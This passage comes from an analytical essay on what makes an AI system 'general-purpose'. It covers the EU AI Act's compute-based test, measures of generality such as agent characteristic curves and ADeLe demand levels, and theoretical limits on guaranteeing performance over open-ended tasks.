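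The AI Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its provisions, weaken the condition further. Recital 98 indicates that models with at least a billion parameters that were trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data should count as general and competent. Self-supervision means learning without answers labelled by people, as language models do in pretraining. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video.

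In July 2025 the Commission turned this into a two-part test. A model is presumed to be general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, or basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission had first proposed 10²² FLOP, as the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes, and raised the figure after a public consultation.

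Training compute combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number. By a common approximation for language models,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model with a billion parameters would therefore reach 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with 100 billion parameters after about 170 billion tokens. A developer can do this calculation before testing the model.

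The Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It chose compute because developers can estimate it fairly easily, and because a precise list of the tasks and capabilities a model must have would not be feasible. It says it may use benchmarks in future, and its Joint Research Centre has since worked on a more direct test.

Competence still matters, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the test as "not an absolute rule". A model that exceeds the threshold is not general-purpose if it lacks generality or competence, and a smaller model is general-purpose if it has both. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a speech transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. It produces text and is well over the threshold, but it doesn't count because it does only one kind of task competently. Another example is a sound-effects generator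 that can produce speech but can't keep it consistent over even a brief conversation. It doesn't count either if sound effects are all it does competently.

These examples show that very poor performance can disqualify a model. None of them concerns a model that usually performs well but sometimes fails, the kind that worries Carchidi. The Commission doesn't say how often a model must succeed at a task to perform it competently. Its interpretation also doesn't bind the EU's Court of Justice, which could in principle interpret "competently" more strictly.

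Classifying a model as general-purpose mostly creates duties to provide information. According to the European Commission, the maker must document the model's intended tasks for companies that build on it and give them enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. The maker has to describe the model honestly, but this duty doesn't commit the maker to any level of performance.

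### Human breadth

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a much more demanding standard. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the range of things it can do and how well it does each. Marcus, who had complained in 2018 that deep learning lacked guarantees, is a co-author.

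"A Definition of AGI" scores models out of 100, with up to 10 points for each of ten broad abilities taken from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and visual processing. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but none for storing new long-term memories.

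The score measures reliability mainly by how well a model avoids hallucination. This earns up to 4 of the 100 points, and both models got zero. In principle, a system that hallucinated often but did everything else perfectly could score 96. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a high total can hide a disabling weakness and recommend publishing the separate scores. They also want testers to rephrase questions, in case a model has learned the specific questions rather than the task they are meant to test.

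A system with the full 100 points would have to be fairly reliable, but no more so than a highly proficient, well-educated person. Such people forget names and make mistakes in arithmetic, so human-level AI wouldn't necessarily come with a guarantee. A model can score far below this and still be general-purpose under the AI Act. GPT-4 scored only 27, but it is the kind of large generative model that the Act gives as a typical example.

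### Did the word once promise a level of performance?

There is little sign that people ever used "general-purpose" about AI in the strict sense that Carchidi suggests it might once have had. Uuk and colleagues report that the concept was rare before work began on the AI Act, and the scattered earlier uses mostly concern breadth. In 1959, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon reported on the General Problem Solver, a program that was general because it applied one method to any problem that could be put in a suitable form, though it could fail to find a solution. In 2013, Casey Bennett and Kris Hauser called a system for simulating medical decisions "general purpose" because it wasn't specific to one disease.

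The nearest precedent, the definition Moës proposed in 2022, does include a level of performance. But its percentage refers to a fixed official test, which didn't exist, and a system that scored 80% might still fail every task of a particular kind. Moës was also proposing how lawmakers should define the term, so his definition isn't evidence of an established meaning.

The expectation more likely comes from computers. Carchidi's phrase "faithfully execute" describes well what a computer does with a program, and people have called computers general-purpose for decades. If that is where the meaning comes from, Carchidi has transferred it from machines that follow exact instructions to systems that have to interpret loose requests. He could reply that buyers make the same transfer. Someone used to computers that always add correctly may well expect the same reliability from a chatbot sold as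 general-purpose. That would be a reason for companies to use the word carefully, but it doesn't show that the word already implies faithful execution when people apply it to AI.

Existing usage therefore only partly supports the first premise. Most people who have defined general-purpose AI expect the system to accomplish its tasks, and the AI Act requires some competence. But none of the definitions collected by Uuk and colleagues requires an expected level of performance on whatever task a user sets.

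### Four hard cases

Four imaginary or simplified systems show where the meanings differ. The first is a pocket calculator. The second is ten specialist programs behind one menu, including a translator, a chess program and a speech transcriber. The third is an assistant that can do any simple task in words, including new ones, and never makes a mistake, but can't do anything difficult. The fourth can do anything an expert can, but fails at random on one attempt in ten.

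| System | No fixed purpose | Many distinct tasks, competently | Some tasks outside its training | Human breadth | Strict standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | No | No | No | No | No, if "any task" means more than arithmetic |
| Bundle of specialists | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Simple assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No, if users set hard tasks |
| Brilliant but erratic system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly | Only if users expect 90% |

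The strict standard needs a separate condition of breadth. Without one, a calculator would qualify, because within the limits of its display it correctly carries out every task that its keys allow anyone to set. The standard would also let a company make a chatbot general-purpose by replacing its text box with three buttons that always worked. The condition has to refer to the tasks that people want done, not just those the system accepts. Use in many fields isn't enough either, because shopkeepers and astronomers both use calculators for the same kind of task.

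The bundle does ten tasks well, so it might satisfy an interim definition that Moës suggested, which required about ten tasks from an official list. *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, separates this kind of generality from the ability to do tasks for which a system had no specific training. Only the second kind counts under the definition of Gutierrez and colleagues. The bundle would probably also fail under the AI Act, which defines a general-purpose *model*, because each of its models is narrow. Its performance is easier to guarantee than a large language model's, because its maker can test each program on its own task, but it can't help with other tasks, such as writing a wedding speech.

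The brilliant system is less troubling than it first appears, because if it fails at random on 10% of attempts at any task, its maker can truthfully guarantee a 90% success rate on every task. Users can improve on that rate by repeating a task and taking the most common answer. If failures are independent and answers are easy to compare, a majority of five runs will be right about 99.1% of the time, and a majority of 19 runs more than 99.999% of the time, Carchidi's figure for sensitive uses.

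Real models' failures can depend heavily on the kind of problem. O1-preview, for example, did much worse at block-stacking once researchers disguised the names in the problems. If a model consistently misunderstands a certain kind of contract clause, asking it 19 times may produce the same wrong answer 19 times. The maker could still measure an average success rate, but a user could learn little from it about how the model would do on a new kind of task.

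The simple assistant has the opposite profile. It would score poorly as AGI, and it fails the strict standard when asked for a difficult proof, even if it declines to attempt one. But many people would trust it over the erratic genius with their errands. Whether it is also more general depends on whether generality requires handling hard tasks as well as many kinds of task, and the meanings above don't settle how to combine breadth with difficulty.

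## Measuring generality as success on every task up to a given difficulty

In 2021, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a way to combine breadth with difficulty. They distinguished two quantities that people usually conflate: capability, which is how hard a task a system can manage, and generality, which is how completely it covers the tasks below that level. A fully general system succeeds at every task up to some difficulty, however low. By this measure, the simple assistant, which never makes a mistake on easy tasks, is fully general but not very capable.

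### The agent characteristic curve

The proposal requires every task to have a difficulty h of 0 or more. For a maze, h might depend on its size. Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that a system gets right. A plot of ψ(h) against h is the system's agent characteristic curve, which usually starts high and falls as tasks get harder.

Capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ψ(h) dh.

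A system that gets everything right up to difficulty 6 and nothing beyond has a capability of 6. Spread then measures how far the curve departs from a clean cut-off like this one:

S = √(2∫hψ(h) dh − Ψ²).

For a given capability, the integral in this formula is smallest when the system succeeds on all the easiest tasks and no others. It then equals Ψ²/2, so S is zero and generality, which is 1/S, is infinite. Replacing a success on an easy task with one on a harder task increases the integral, which raises S and lowers generality.

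### Three systems with the same capability

Suppose difficulties run from 0 to 10 and three systems each have a capability of 6.

| System | Tasks it gets right | ∫hψ(h) dh | Spread S | Generality 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | All up to 6, none above | 18 | 0 | Infinite |
| Flat | 60% at every difficulty | 30 | √24 ≈ 4.9 | 0.20 |
| Inverted | None below 4, all above | 42 | √48 ≈ 6.9 | 0.14 |

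On a test with equally many tasks at each difficulty, all three would score 60%.

Suppose a user has seen each system complete a task of difficulty 5 and has a new task of difficulty 3. She can give the new task to the cut-off system without checking the result, because that system never fails a task easier than one it has completed. The flat system has a 60% chance of success, the same as on the harder task, so she has to check its result. The inverted system will fail.

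The inverted system's failures are predictable in principle, since someone who knew its whole curve could safely use it on tasks above difficulty 4. But it fails only on easy tasks, which people are least likely to check. People ordinarily assume that a system that succeeds on a hard task will also succeed on an easier one, and that assumption is justified only for the cut-off system.

A flat curve averages over kinds of task, so it doesn't show whether the system fails at random or only on certain kinds, such as chemistry. If the average is 100%, there are no failures of either sort.

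Most real systems lie between these extremes, and for them S is a poor guide to how far they can be trusted. Suppose one system gets 99% of tasks right up to difficulty 6 and none above, while another never fails below 5, after which its success rate falls steadily to zero at 7. Their spreads are almost the same, at 0.60 and 0.58. A user could leave the second system unchecked on any task below 5, but the first would fail one task in 100 even among the easiest. A buyer who wants a guarantee should therefore ask for the curve of success against difficulty, or for the difficulty up to which success stays above a stated rate.

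The formula also needs a minimum capability alongside it, because a program that fails every task has a spread of zero too.

### A weaker version of the strict standard

The strict standard requires an expected level of performance on any task. The 2021 proposal limits the difficulty but still requires success on every task below the limit. A model that could draft a simple letter and plan a simple journey but not add up a short bill would not be fully general, even if it could prove difficult theorems.

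Requiring success only up to a given difficulty means a general system no longer has to do everything, so the standard is easier to defend against the objection that no person could meet it. But people don't always succeed at every task below a certain difficulty either. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 496 people 23 maze puzzles of varying difficulty, and about 13% of the people tended to fail more on the easier mazes. Some of that may be chance, since each person attempted so few mazes.

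A maker could also use the limit to state an operating envelope, promising success on any text-based task up to a certain difficulty instead of listing tasks. The promise could cover tasks the maker hadn't anticipated, as long as someone could tell how hard a new task was before the system attempted it. The maker would still have to say what kinds of task count, because even a system that only does sums, such as a pocket calculator, can have a clean cut-off.

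### Generality as average performance

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that developers should judge models by generality instead of intelligence. They point out that scores on intelligence-style tests, such as the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, are a weak guide to which models people prefer or which do best on practical tasks. They define generality as expected performance,

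E_{t∼Q}[f(t)],

where f(t) is the model's score on task t and Q is the task distribution.

This number depends heavily on Q. If all difficulties from 0 to 10 are equally common, the three systems above are equally general. If 90% of tasks are easier than 4 and the rest are spread evenly from 4 to 10, the cut-off system scores 93%, the flat system 60% and the inverted system 10%.

Dhar and colleagues recognize the problem. In the same paper they argue that an average can't distinguish a system that fails only trivial tasks from one that fails only the hardest, and that evaluation must use the shape of the curve. They then define generality a second time, as 1/S, and credit the idea to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. But their formula for spread is different:

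S² = ∫(h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh,

where h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the system gets right. For a perfect cut-off at difficulty c, this gives S = √(c³/12), which grows with c.

| System | Spread, 2021 formula | Spread, Dhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 6 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Cut-off at 8 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Flat | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Inverted | 6.9 | 4.2 |

The formula penalizes a perfect system for being more capable. If its cut-off rises from 6 to 8, the system gains successes and loses none, but its generality falls from 0.24 to 0.15. This is because the formula measures how widely successes are scattered around their average, and a more capable system succeeds over a wider range.

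It also doesn't depend on where that range lies, so it gives the cut-off system and the inverted system the same score. That contradicts the paper's explanation that a small spread means success on the easier tasks followed by a clean decline. Dividing by capability would not fix either fault. The 2021 formula avoids both because it compares each curve with a perfect cut-off of the same capability.

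### Giving real tasks a difficulty

Real requests don't come with a difficulty rating. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for assigning one, called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels").

ADeLe replaces the single difficulty h with 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two record how unusual a task is and how long a competent person would need for it. A rubric describes each level and gives examples. In one well-known puzzle, a girl leaves her marble in a basket, someone moves it while she is away, and the solver must say where she will look for it. The puzzle might need level 4 in understanding other minds but level 0 in reasoning about quantities.

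The language model GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, the levels it assigned had an average correlation of 0.86 with a consensus of five people.

For each scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured, then fit an S-shaped curve to the model's results. They define ability as the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success. For knowledge of natural science, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3. It got 62% of the relevant questions right, but that score depends on how many of them are hard. Repeating the hardest questions 500 times would lower the score to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3.

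The model's ability in this sense is a difficulty level well above the one at which a user could stop checking its work. Suppose, for illustration, that its odds of success improve tenfold with each level down from 4.3. The model would succeed on about 91% of tasks at level 3.3 and 99% at level 2.3. Even at level 0 it would succeed on only 99.995%, short of the 99.999% that Carchidi wants for sensitive uses.

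With several scales, a system has a profile of abilities and each task has a profile of demands. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The system will probably fail, because the task needs level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2. Anyone can make this comparison before running the system, even for a kind of task that nobody has tried.

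### A possible test for the AI Act

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model requires competence but sets no minimum level. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (2025) shows how a regulator could use ADeLe to set one. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, again including Hernández-Orallo, wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

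From a list of 14 cognitive abilities, they choose four domains that they consider most relevant:

- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualization, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They accept that another choice could be defensible. Theirs leaves out planning and metacognition, which includes judging one's own confidence. A user deciding when to trust a model might care more about metacognition than about some of the four they chose.

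An evaluator would test the model in each domain without human help and find the level at which it succeeds half the time. To make the levels easier to interpret, Burden and colleagues suggest rescaling them against people, so that one person in 10 could do a level 1 task, one in 1,000 a level 3 task, and so on. Confirming that a task belonged at level 5 would take about 100,000 people, so the researchers propose testing people on the middle levels and extrapolating, or recruiting experts for the hardest tasks. The evaluator would also have to choose the reference group, since a science question that most of the public can't answer may be routine for graduates.

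The evaluator then combines the domain scores. An arithmetic mean lets a strong domain make up for a weak one, while geometric and harmonic means penalize weak domains more. For example, a model with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1 has an arithmetic mean of 4.0, a geometric mean of 3.3 and a harmonic mean of 2.5. The evaluator can instead set a pass mark for each domain and require a certain number of passes.

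Burden and colleagues applied these rules to 15 models, using the original ADeLe levels without the human rescaling. The table's verdicts for nine of these models follow from the arithmetic means.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Passes at 3.5 | Passes at 4.0 | Passes at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.19 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.40 | Yes | Yes | No |
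| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 4.40 | 4.34 | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 4.13 | 4.09 | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.84 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.70 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 3.68 | 3.64 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 3.63 | 3.58 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.26 | No | No | No |

The other six models all score below 3, so eight of the 15 pass at a threshold of 3.5, four at 4.0 and one at 4.5. The choice of mean doesn't change these results, because the models' scores are fairly even across the domains. The choice of threshold matters much more. The study's text describes 4.0 as a sensible threshold that GPT-4o would meet, but its table lists GPT-4o's score as 3.90. At 4.0, GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used chatbot models, would not count as general-purpose, although a model with 14 billion parameters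 would.

If a model must pass in every domain, the number of qualifying models falls quickly as the pass mark rises. Burden and colleagues suggest requiring three domains out of four as one possible rule, because even the best models have occasional blind spots. That is reasonable for deciding who has to file documents with a regulator, but less reasonable as a basis for trust, since a user whose task falls in the blind spot isn't helped by the model's passes in the other three.

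The framework also does not calculate spread. It measures the level each ability reaches but not how reliably the model succeeds on tasks below that level. Two models could both have an ability of 4.0 even if one of them failed a fifth of the easiest tasks. The framework therefore tests capability in several domains, and a model could pass it without being general in the 2021 sense.

The strongest of the 15 models, o1, already averages above 5 on scales whose highest defined level is "5 or above". A regulator would need harder questions to tell current models apart. Burden and colleagues also recommend revising any threshold periodically.

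### Predicting success on unseen tasks

If demand levels capture what makes tasks hard, they should help predict which tasks a model will fail. Zhou and colleagues tested this by building an assessor for each of the 15 models. An assessor is a separate, much smaller program that estimates the model's chance of success on a question. These assessors used only the 18 demand levels and a number for how hard the answer is to guess.

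They used AUROC to measure discrimination, which is how well the estimates separate successes from failures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. They also measured calibration, which is how closely the estimates match actual success rates. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate models.

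| What the assessor had to predict | AUROC | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from tasks in its training data | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Tasks left out of its training data | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Whole benchmarks left out of its training data | 0.75 | 4 points |

An alternative assessor, a language model that the researchers trained on the text of the questions, also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but its score fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. The demand levels therefore seem to generalize to unfamiliar tasks better than patterns in the wording do. Burden and colleagues describe scores of 0.85 or higher as routine for ADeLe, which is too generous, because only five of the 15 models reached that level even on familiar tasks.

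These results are good for a forecast but far from a guarantee. At 0.75, the assessor ranks a failure above a success about one time in four. Good calibration helps a firm estimate how many of 1,000 new tasks a model will get right, but it doesn't show a user whether the model will get her one contract right. Neither measure shows how many tasks she could safely leave unchecked.

The left-out tasks were also new only to the assessor. They came from published benchmarks of text questions with gradable answers, and developers may well have trained the language models on similar questions. Predictability on new benchmarks fell most for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and include most of today's leading models. The AUROC for these models fell by 0.05 to 0.11. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the training data and a shortage of very hard questions,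 and they expect broader coverage to restore the lost accuracy. They published these figures in March 2025, and the study appeared in Nature in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

### Whose difficulty?

The main objection to all these measures is that difficulty depends on who is doing the task. Zhou and colleagues themselves note that a model may solve very hard university mathematics but make mistakes in basic arithmetic, and a 2024 study in Nature found that models make errors on tasks people consider easy. If a human scale puts tasks in the wrong order for a model, the model's success rate won't fall steadily as rated difficulty rises, and its maker can't state a clear limit up to which it succeeds.

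A developer could instead rank tasks by how often the model fails them, but that would make the measure circular. The inverted system, which fails everything below 4, would become a perfect cut-off system if the tasks it completes were renumbered from 0 to 6 and the tasks it fails from 6 to 10. Any system that either always passes or always fails each task would look fully general on a scale derived from its own failures. Ranking tasks by the results of many models is less circular, but the scale would shift whenever new models were added. Some tasks have a measure of difficulty that depends on neither people nor models, such as the number of steps in a maze, but others, such as writing a wedding speech, do not.

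There is a strong case for measuring difficulty on a human scale when the purpose is to decide whether to trust a model. People choose what to check partly by how hard it looks to them, so if a model fails at tasks its users find easy, they will miss some of its errors. A measure of generality ought to count such failures against the model. Part of the objection to a human scale is therefore about a flaw in the model that the scale reveals.

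The objection is more serious for prediction. ADeLe's rubrics draw heavily on human psychology, and a task may be hard for a model because of something that none of the 18 scales measures. Zhou and colleagues reply that there are no true levels to discover and that people are not the gold standard, so a rubric must also be judged by how well it predicts results. Judged that way, their scales capture much of what makes tasks hard for models, but less of it on unfamiliar benchmarks.

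GPT-4o assigned the levels and was also one of the 15 models. It was the most predictable of them, with an AUROC of 0.88, so its ratings might partly reflect which tasks are hard for GPT-4o itself. Any such effect is probably small, since Llama 3.1 405B, from a different company, was almost as predictable from the same ratings, with an AUROC of 0.87.

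## Whether any system can be guaranteed over an open-ended set of tasks

Even good difficulty ratings predict a model's failures less well on unfamiliar kinds of task, and users of general-purpose models keep inventing new kinds. Their tasks form an open-ended set, meaning one that nobody can list or sample in advance. A proof about a sorting program can cover infinitely many lists because one specification describes every list and what the program should do with it. An open-ended set has no such specification, and this is the obstacle to a guarantee, rather than the number of tasks. Several mathematical results seem to show that no system could be guaranteed over such a set.

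### Tasks that no program can do

Some computer programs finish and others run forever. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, which will happen. If a checker could do this, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction. The program would run forever if the checker predicted that it would finish, and stop if the checker predicted that it would run forever, so the checker would be wrong either way.

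In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) uses the undecidability of the halting problem to argue that AGI cannot mean the ability to solve any problem. An unrestricted set of tasks includes the halting problem, and no algorithm can guarantee success on it. If someone restricts the tasks until success becomes possible, he argues, that success depends entirely on the restriction, and "universal" means only competent in a bounded domain.

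The usual reply is to accept the restriction, which can be very mild. A time limit makes the halting problem solvable, because running a program for an hour shows whether it finishes within an hour. Limiting the length of requests also works in principle, because a finite table could then hold the right answer to every possible request, although nobody knows how to fill it in. Nobody who buys a chatbot expects it to solve the halting problem, so a defender of the strict standard could also say that a chatbot performs as expected on such a task if it admits that it can't do it.

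Majumdar's second point is therefore hasty. "Any task in words that a competent adult could finish in a week" is a restriction, but it allows far more than people usually mean by a bounded domain. He is right, though, that the maker has to state the restriction, since it is part of the system's operating envelope.

### No free lunch

The next argument applies even to tasks that programs can do. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with an example about breakfast. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the mornings before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for predicting. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over all eight histories,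 every rule is wrong half the time, including one that predicts a bad breakfast after a tasty one.

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and others proved that if all possible problems are equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on average on cases outside their training data. Majumdar concludes that a method can be good at some problems only by being bad at others, so nobody can speak of general learning without specifying a task distribution.

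The weak point is the assumption that all problems are equally likely. If all eight breakfast histories are equally likely, each morning is an independent coin toss, and the past contains no information about the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption absurd for any real situation.

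Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives exact conditions under which all methods of optimization, or searching for the best of many possible solutions, perform equally well on average over a set of problems. This happens only if every problem in the set is equally likely and shuffling the scores among a problem's solutions always gives another problem in the set. The paper reports that practical classes of problems are unlikely to meet these conditions. In route planning, for example, a small change to a short route usually gives another fairly short route, and shuffling the scores would destroy that pattern.

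Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measured how far real data are from random using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. The chance that a random string of bits can be shortened by k bits or more is at most 2^(1−k), which for 30 bits is about 1 in 540 million. Real datasets can be shortened a great deal. Goldblum and colleagues also rearranged tables about airline delays and clicks on advertisements into images and trained vision networks on them. The networks still learned well, apparently because both they and the data are biased towards simple patterns.

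Simplicity can support an actual guarantee. If a learned rule compresses to K bits and fits n training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For a rule of 10,000 bits, a million examples and 95% confidence, the last term is about 0.06, so the error on new cases is at most six percentage points higher than on the training examples. The formula holds for any problem, but it is useful only if a fairly simple rule fits the data.

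The new cases must also come from the same distribution as the training examples. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish between problems that a method learns badly and a trained model's failures on cases unlike its training data. Their reply to the no-free-lunch theorems concerns the first, and gives good reason to think that one method can learn many kinds of task if it gets examples of each. But a user with an unanticipated task is asking the model to do it without having trained on examples of it.

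Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that nobody need believe that all problems are equally likely. But he points out that rejecting this assumption doesn't by itself show which method to use, because a method's performance depends on how well it fits the problems that arise. In cross-validation, for example, a researcher tests several methods on held-out data and picks the best. Picking the worst would do equally well on average over all possible problems. Every scientist prefers to pick the best, and so relies on some assumption about the world that Wolpert says nobody has managed to write down.

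Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw a more hopeful conclusion from much the same facts. No method that uses only data can succeed on every problem, but many standard methods also take an explicit assumption about the problem as an input, and theorists can prove that such a method does about as well as the assumption allows. The guarantee is conditional on that assumption. For a language model, the assumption would be that new tasks share enough structure with human text and with the tasks developers grade in post-training. That has been true of a wide range of tasks, but nobody can check it for a kind of task that doesn't exist yet.

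### Certifying programs

Even if a reliable system existed, perhaps nobody could verify that it was reliable. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none does. Suppose a certifier could tell whether any program sorts lists correctly. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, sorts the list. The new program sorts correctly exactly when P finishes, so the certifier would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

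Majumdar applies the theorem to AGI, which he treats as a property of a system's behaviour. He concludes that no computable procedure can certify AGI correctly in all cases. In particular, a system couldn't certify itself or an improved successor.

Rice's theorem rules out only a single procedure that works for every program. It is still possible to prove that a particular program sorts correctly. A certifier could also approve only the programs it can prove correct and answer "don't know" for the rest. It would fail to approve some correct programs, but every program it approved would be correct.

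Restricting the kind of program can also help. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) consider whether a given text generator could ever output a given string. No procedure can answer this for all generators, but one can for any generator that produces text one token at a time with a finite amount of computation per token, as today's language models do. Roughly, the procedure follows the string token by token and checks that the generator gives each one a nonzero probability.

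Majumdar's setting is also restricted, because his systems work within fixed limits on time and computing power, so anyone can run one on a task and see how it does. If it is also possible to compute how likely each task is, a tester could in principle run the system on enough tasks to make up 99.9% of the probability and find its true success rate to within 0.1 percentage points. This might take longer than the age of the universe, but it is computable, and greater precision would settle whether the system meets a required rate unless its true rate exactly equals that rate. Rice's theorem also doesn't rule out ordinary testing on a sample, which is faster and gives an answer with 95% confidence instead of certainty.

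The real obstacle to a proof about a language model is more mundane: nobody has a formal description of a good contract summary.

### Valid answers and full coverage

Kalavasis and colleagues' main result concerns a different pair of demands, consistency and breadth. In their model, a "language" is an infinite set of valid strings, such as all true statements of some kind. A generator receives a list of candidate languages, one of which is the target, along with random examples from the target, and must produce new valid strings. It achieves *consistency* if, as examples accumulate, the chance that it could output anything invalid or already seen falls to zero. It achieves *breadth* if the chance that it could output every unseen valid string rises to one.

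*PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) notes that either goal is easy to meet alone, since a generator can avoid hallucination by memorizing its training examples or achieve full breadth by outputting every possible string. Memorizing would break Kalavasis and colleagues' rule against repeating examples, but Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had already shown in 2024 that a generator can eventually produce only new, valid strings for a target language from any collection that can be put in a numbered list. Their method tended to draw from an ever narrower part of the target language, and they asked whether this was avoidable.

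An example with integers suggests why no system may be able to offer such a guarantee. Suppose a generator sees examples from a target set and must produce more of its members. The target is either all integers, or all those from −1 upwards, or all those from −2 upwards, and so on. If the smallest example is −40, a generator that never goes below −40 will make no mistakes, but it will miss infinitely many numbers if the target is all integers. A generator that at some point starts treating the target as all integers will produce invalid numbers if the target actually starts at −40. More examples don't resolve this, because any finite number of them fits both the set of all integers and a set with a lower limit.

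Kalavasis and colleagues proved that this happens for every collection in which examples alone can't eventually identify the target, which includes most interesting collections. Their proof assumed that it's possible to determine whether the generator could output a given string, as it is for language models. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) later removed that assumption.

The generator is also given only valid examples. If it could learn that −41 is invalid, the puzzle about the whole numbers would be solved. Kalavasis and colleagues show that with both valid and invalid examples, consistency and breadth are possible together for any collection that can be put in a numbered list. They take this as a reason to think human feedback in post-training matters, and they say their impossibility result does not rule out further progress.

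Breadth is also a strict requirement here, since the generator must produce every valid string it hasn't seen. Kleinberg and Fan Wei relaxed it by ranking the strings, for instance by importance, and asking what share of the top n strings the generator eventually produces as n grows. They found that there is a generator that always achieves a share of at least half while eventually making no errors. A generator can't do better in general because it gets no credit for strings it has already seen as examples, and a hostile source of examples could present about half the strings before the generator produces them.

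Later work shows how much depends on exactly what coverage means.

- Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, require good coverage in every sufficiently large region, so that a generator can't neglect one topic and make up for it elsewhere. For some collections, the best guaranteed coverage is then zero. When strings vary along two or more dimensions, there may be no best generator, because improving the guarantee for one target can worsen it for another.
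- Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, give each string a deadline that depends on its rank. For some collections, a generator that eventually stops making errors can guarantee no coverage at all under any deadlines. If errors may continue at a rate that falls towards zero, half is possible again, provided the deadlines grow fast enough. If the string ranked i is due by step i², for example, the error rate after t steps can't fall much faster than 1/√t.
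- Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, study collections too large for a numbered list. For any error rate above zero, they construct a collection for which a generator can achieve that rate in the long run but no lower one. For another collection, whatever the generator does, there is a target and an order of examples for which it never produces a single correct string.

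These results count against a guarantee only if a general-purpose model must have breadth in this sense. Someone who asks for a contract summary needs one sound summary, not a model that can produce every sound summary. The trade-off matters more for tasks such as listing all possible causes of a symptom, where leaving out a valid answer is a mistake.

However, a user can't tell from the positive results whether a generator has seen enough examples yet. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator stops making errors after some finite number of examples, but that number depends on the unknown target and the order of the examples. In Kalavasis and colleagues' version, the chance of error falls exponentially, but at a rate that depends on the unknown distribution.

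### How much a change in the tasks can do

Majumdar's central claim is that a system can be general only relative to a given set of tasks, a task distribution, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. His definition combines nine requirements, of which the simplest is breadth. A system has breadth if it scores at least θ on at least a share 1 − δ of tasks drawn from the distribution, for example at least 0.8 on at least 95% of tasks.

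Whether a system meets the standard depends on the distribution of tasks. A system that does one task well and another badly can meet the standard if users bring only the first, but fails if they bring only the second. Less extreme changes in the distribution can have a similar effect. For example, o1-preview did poorly on block-stacking problems with disguised names.

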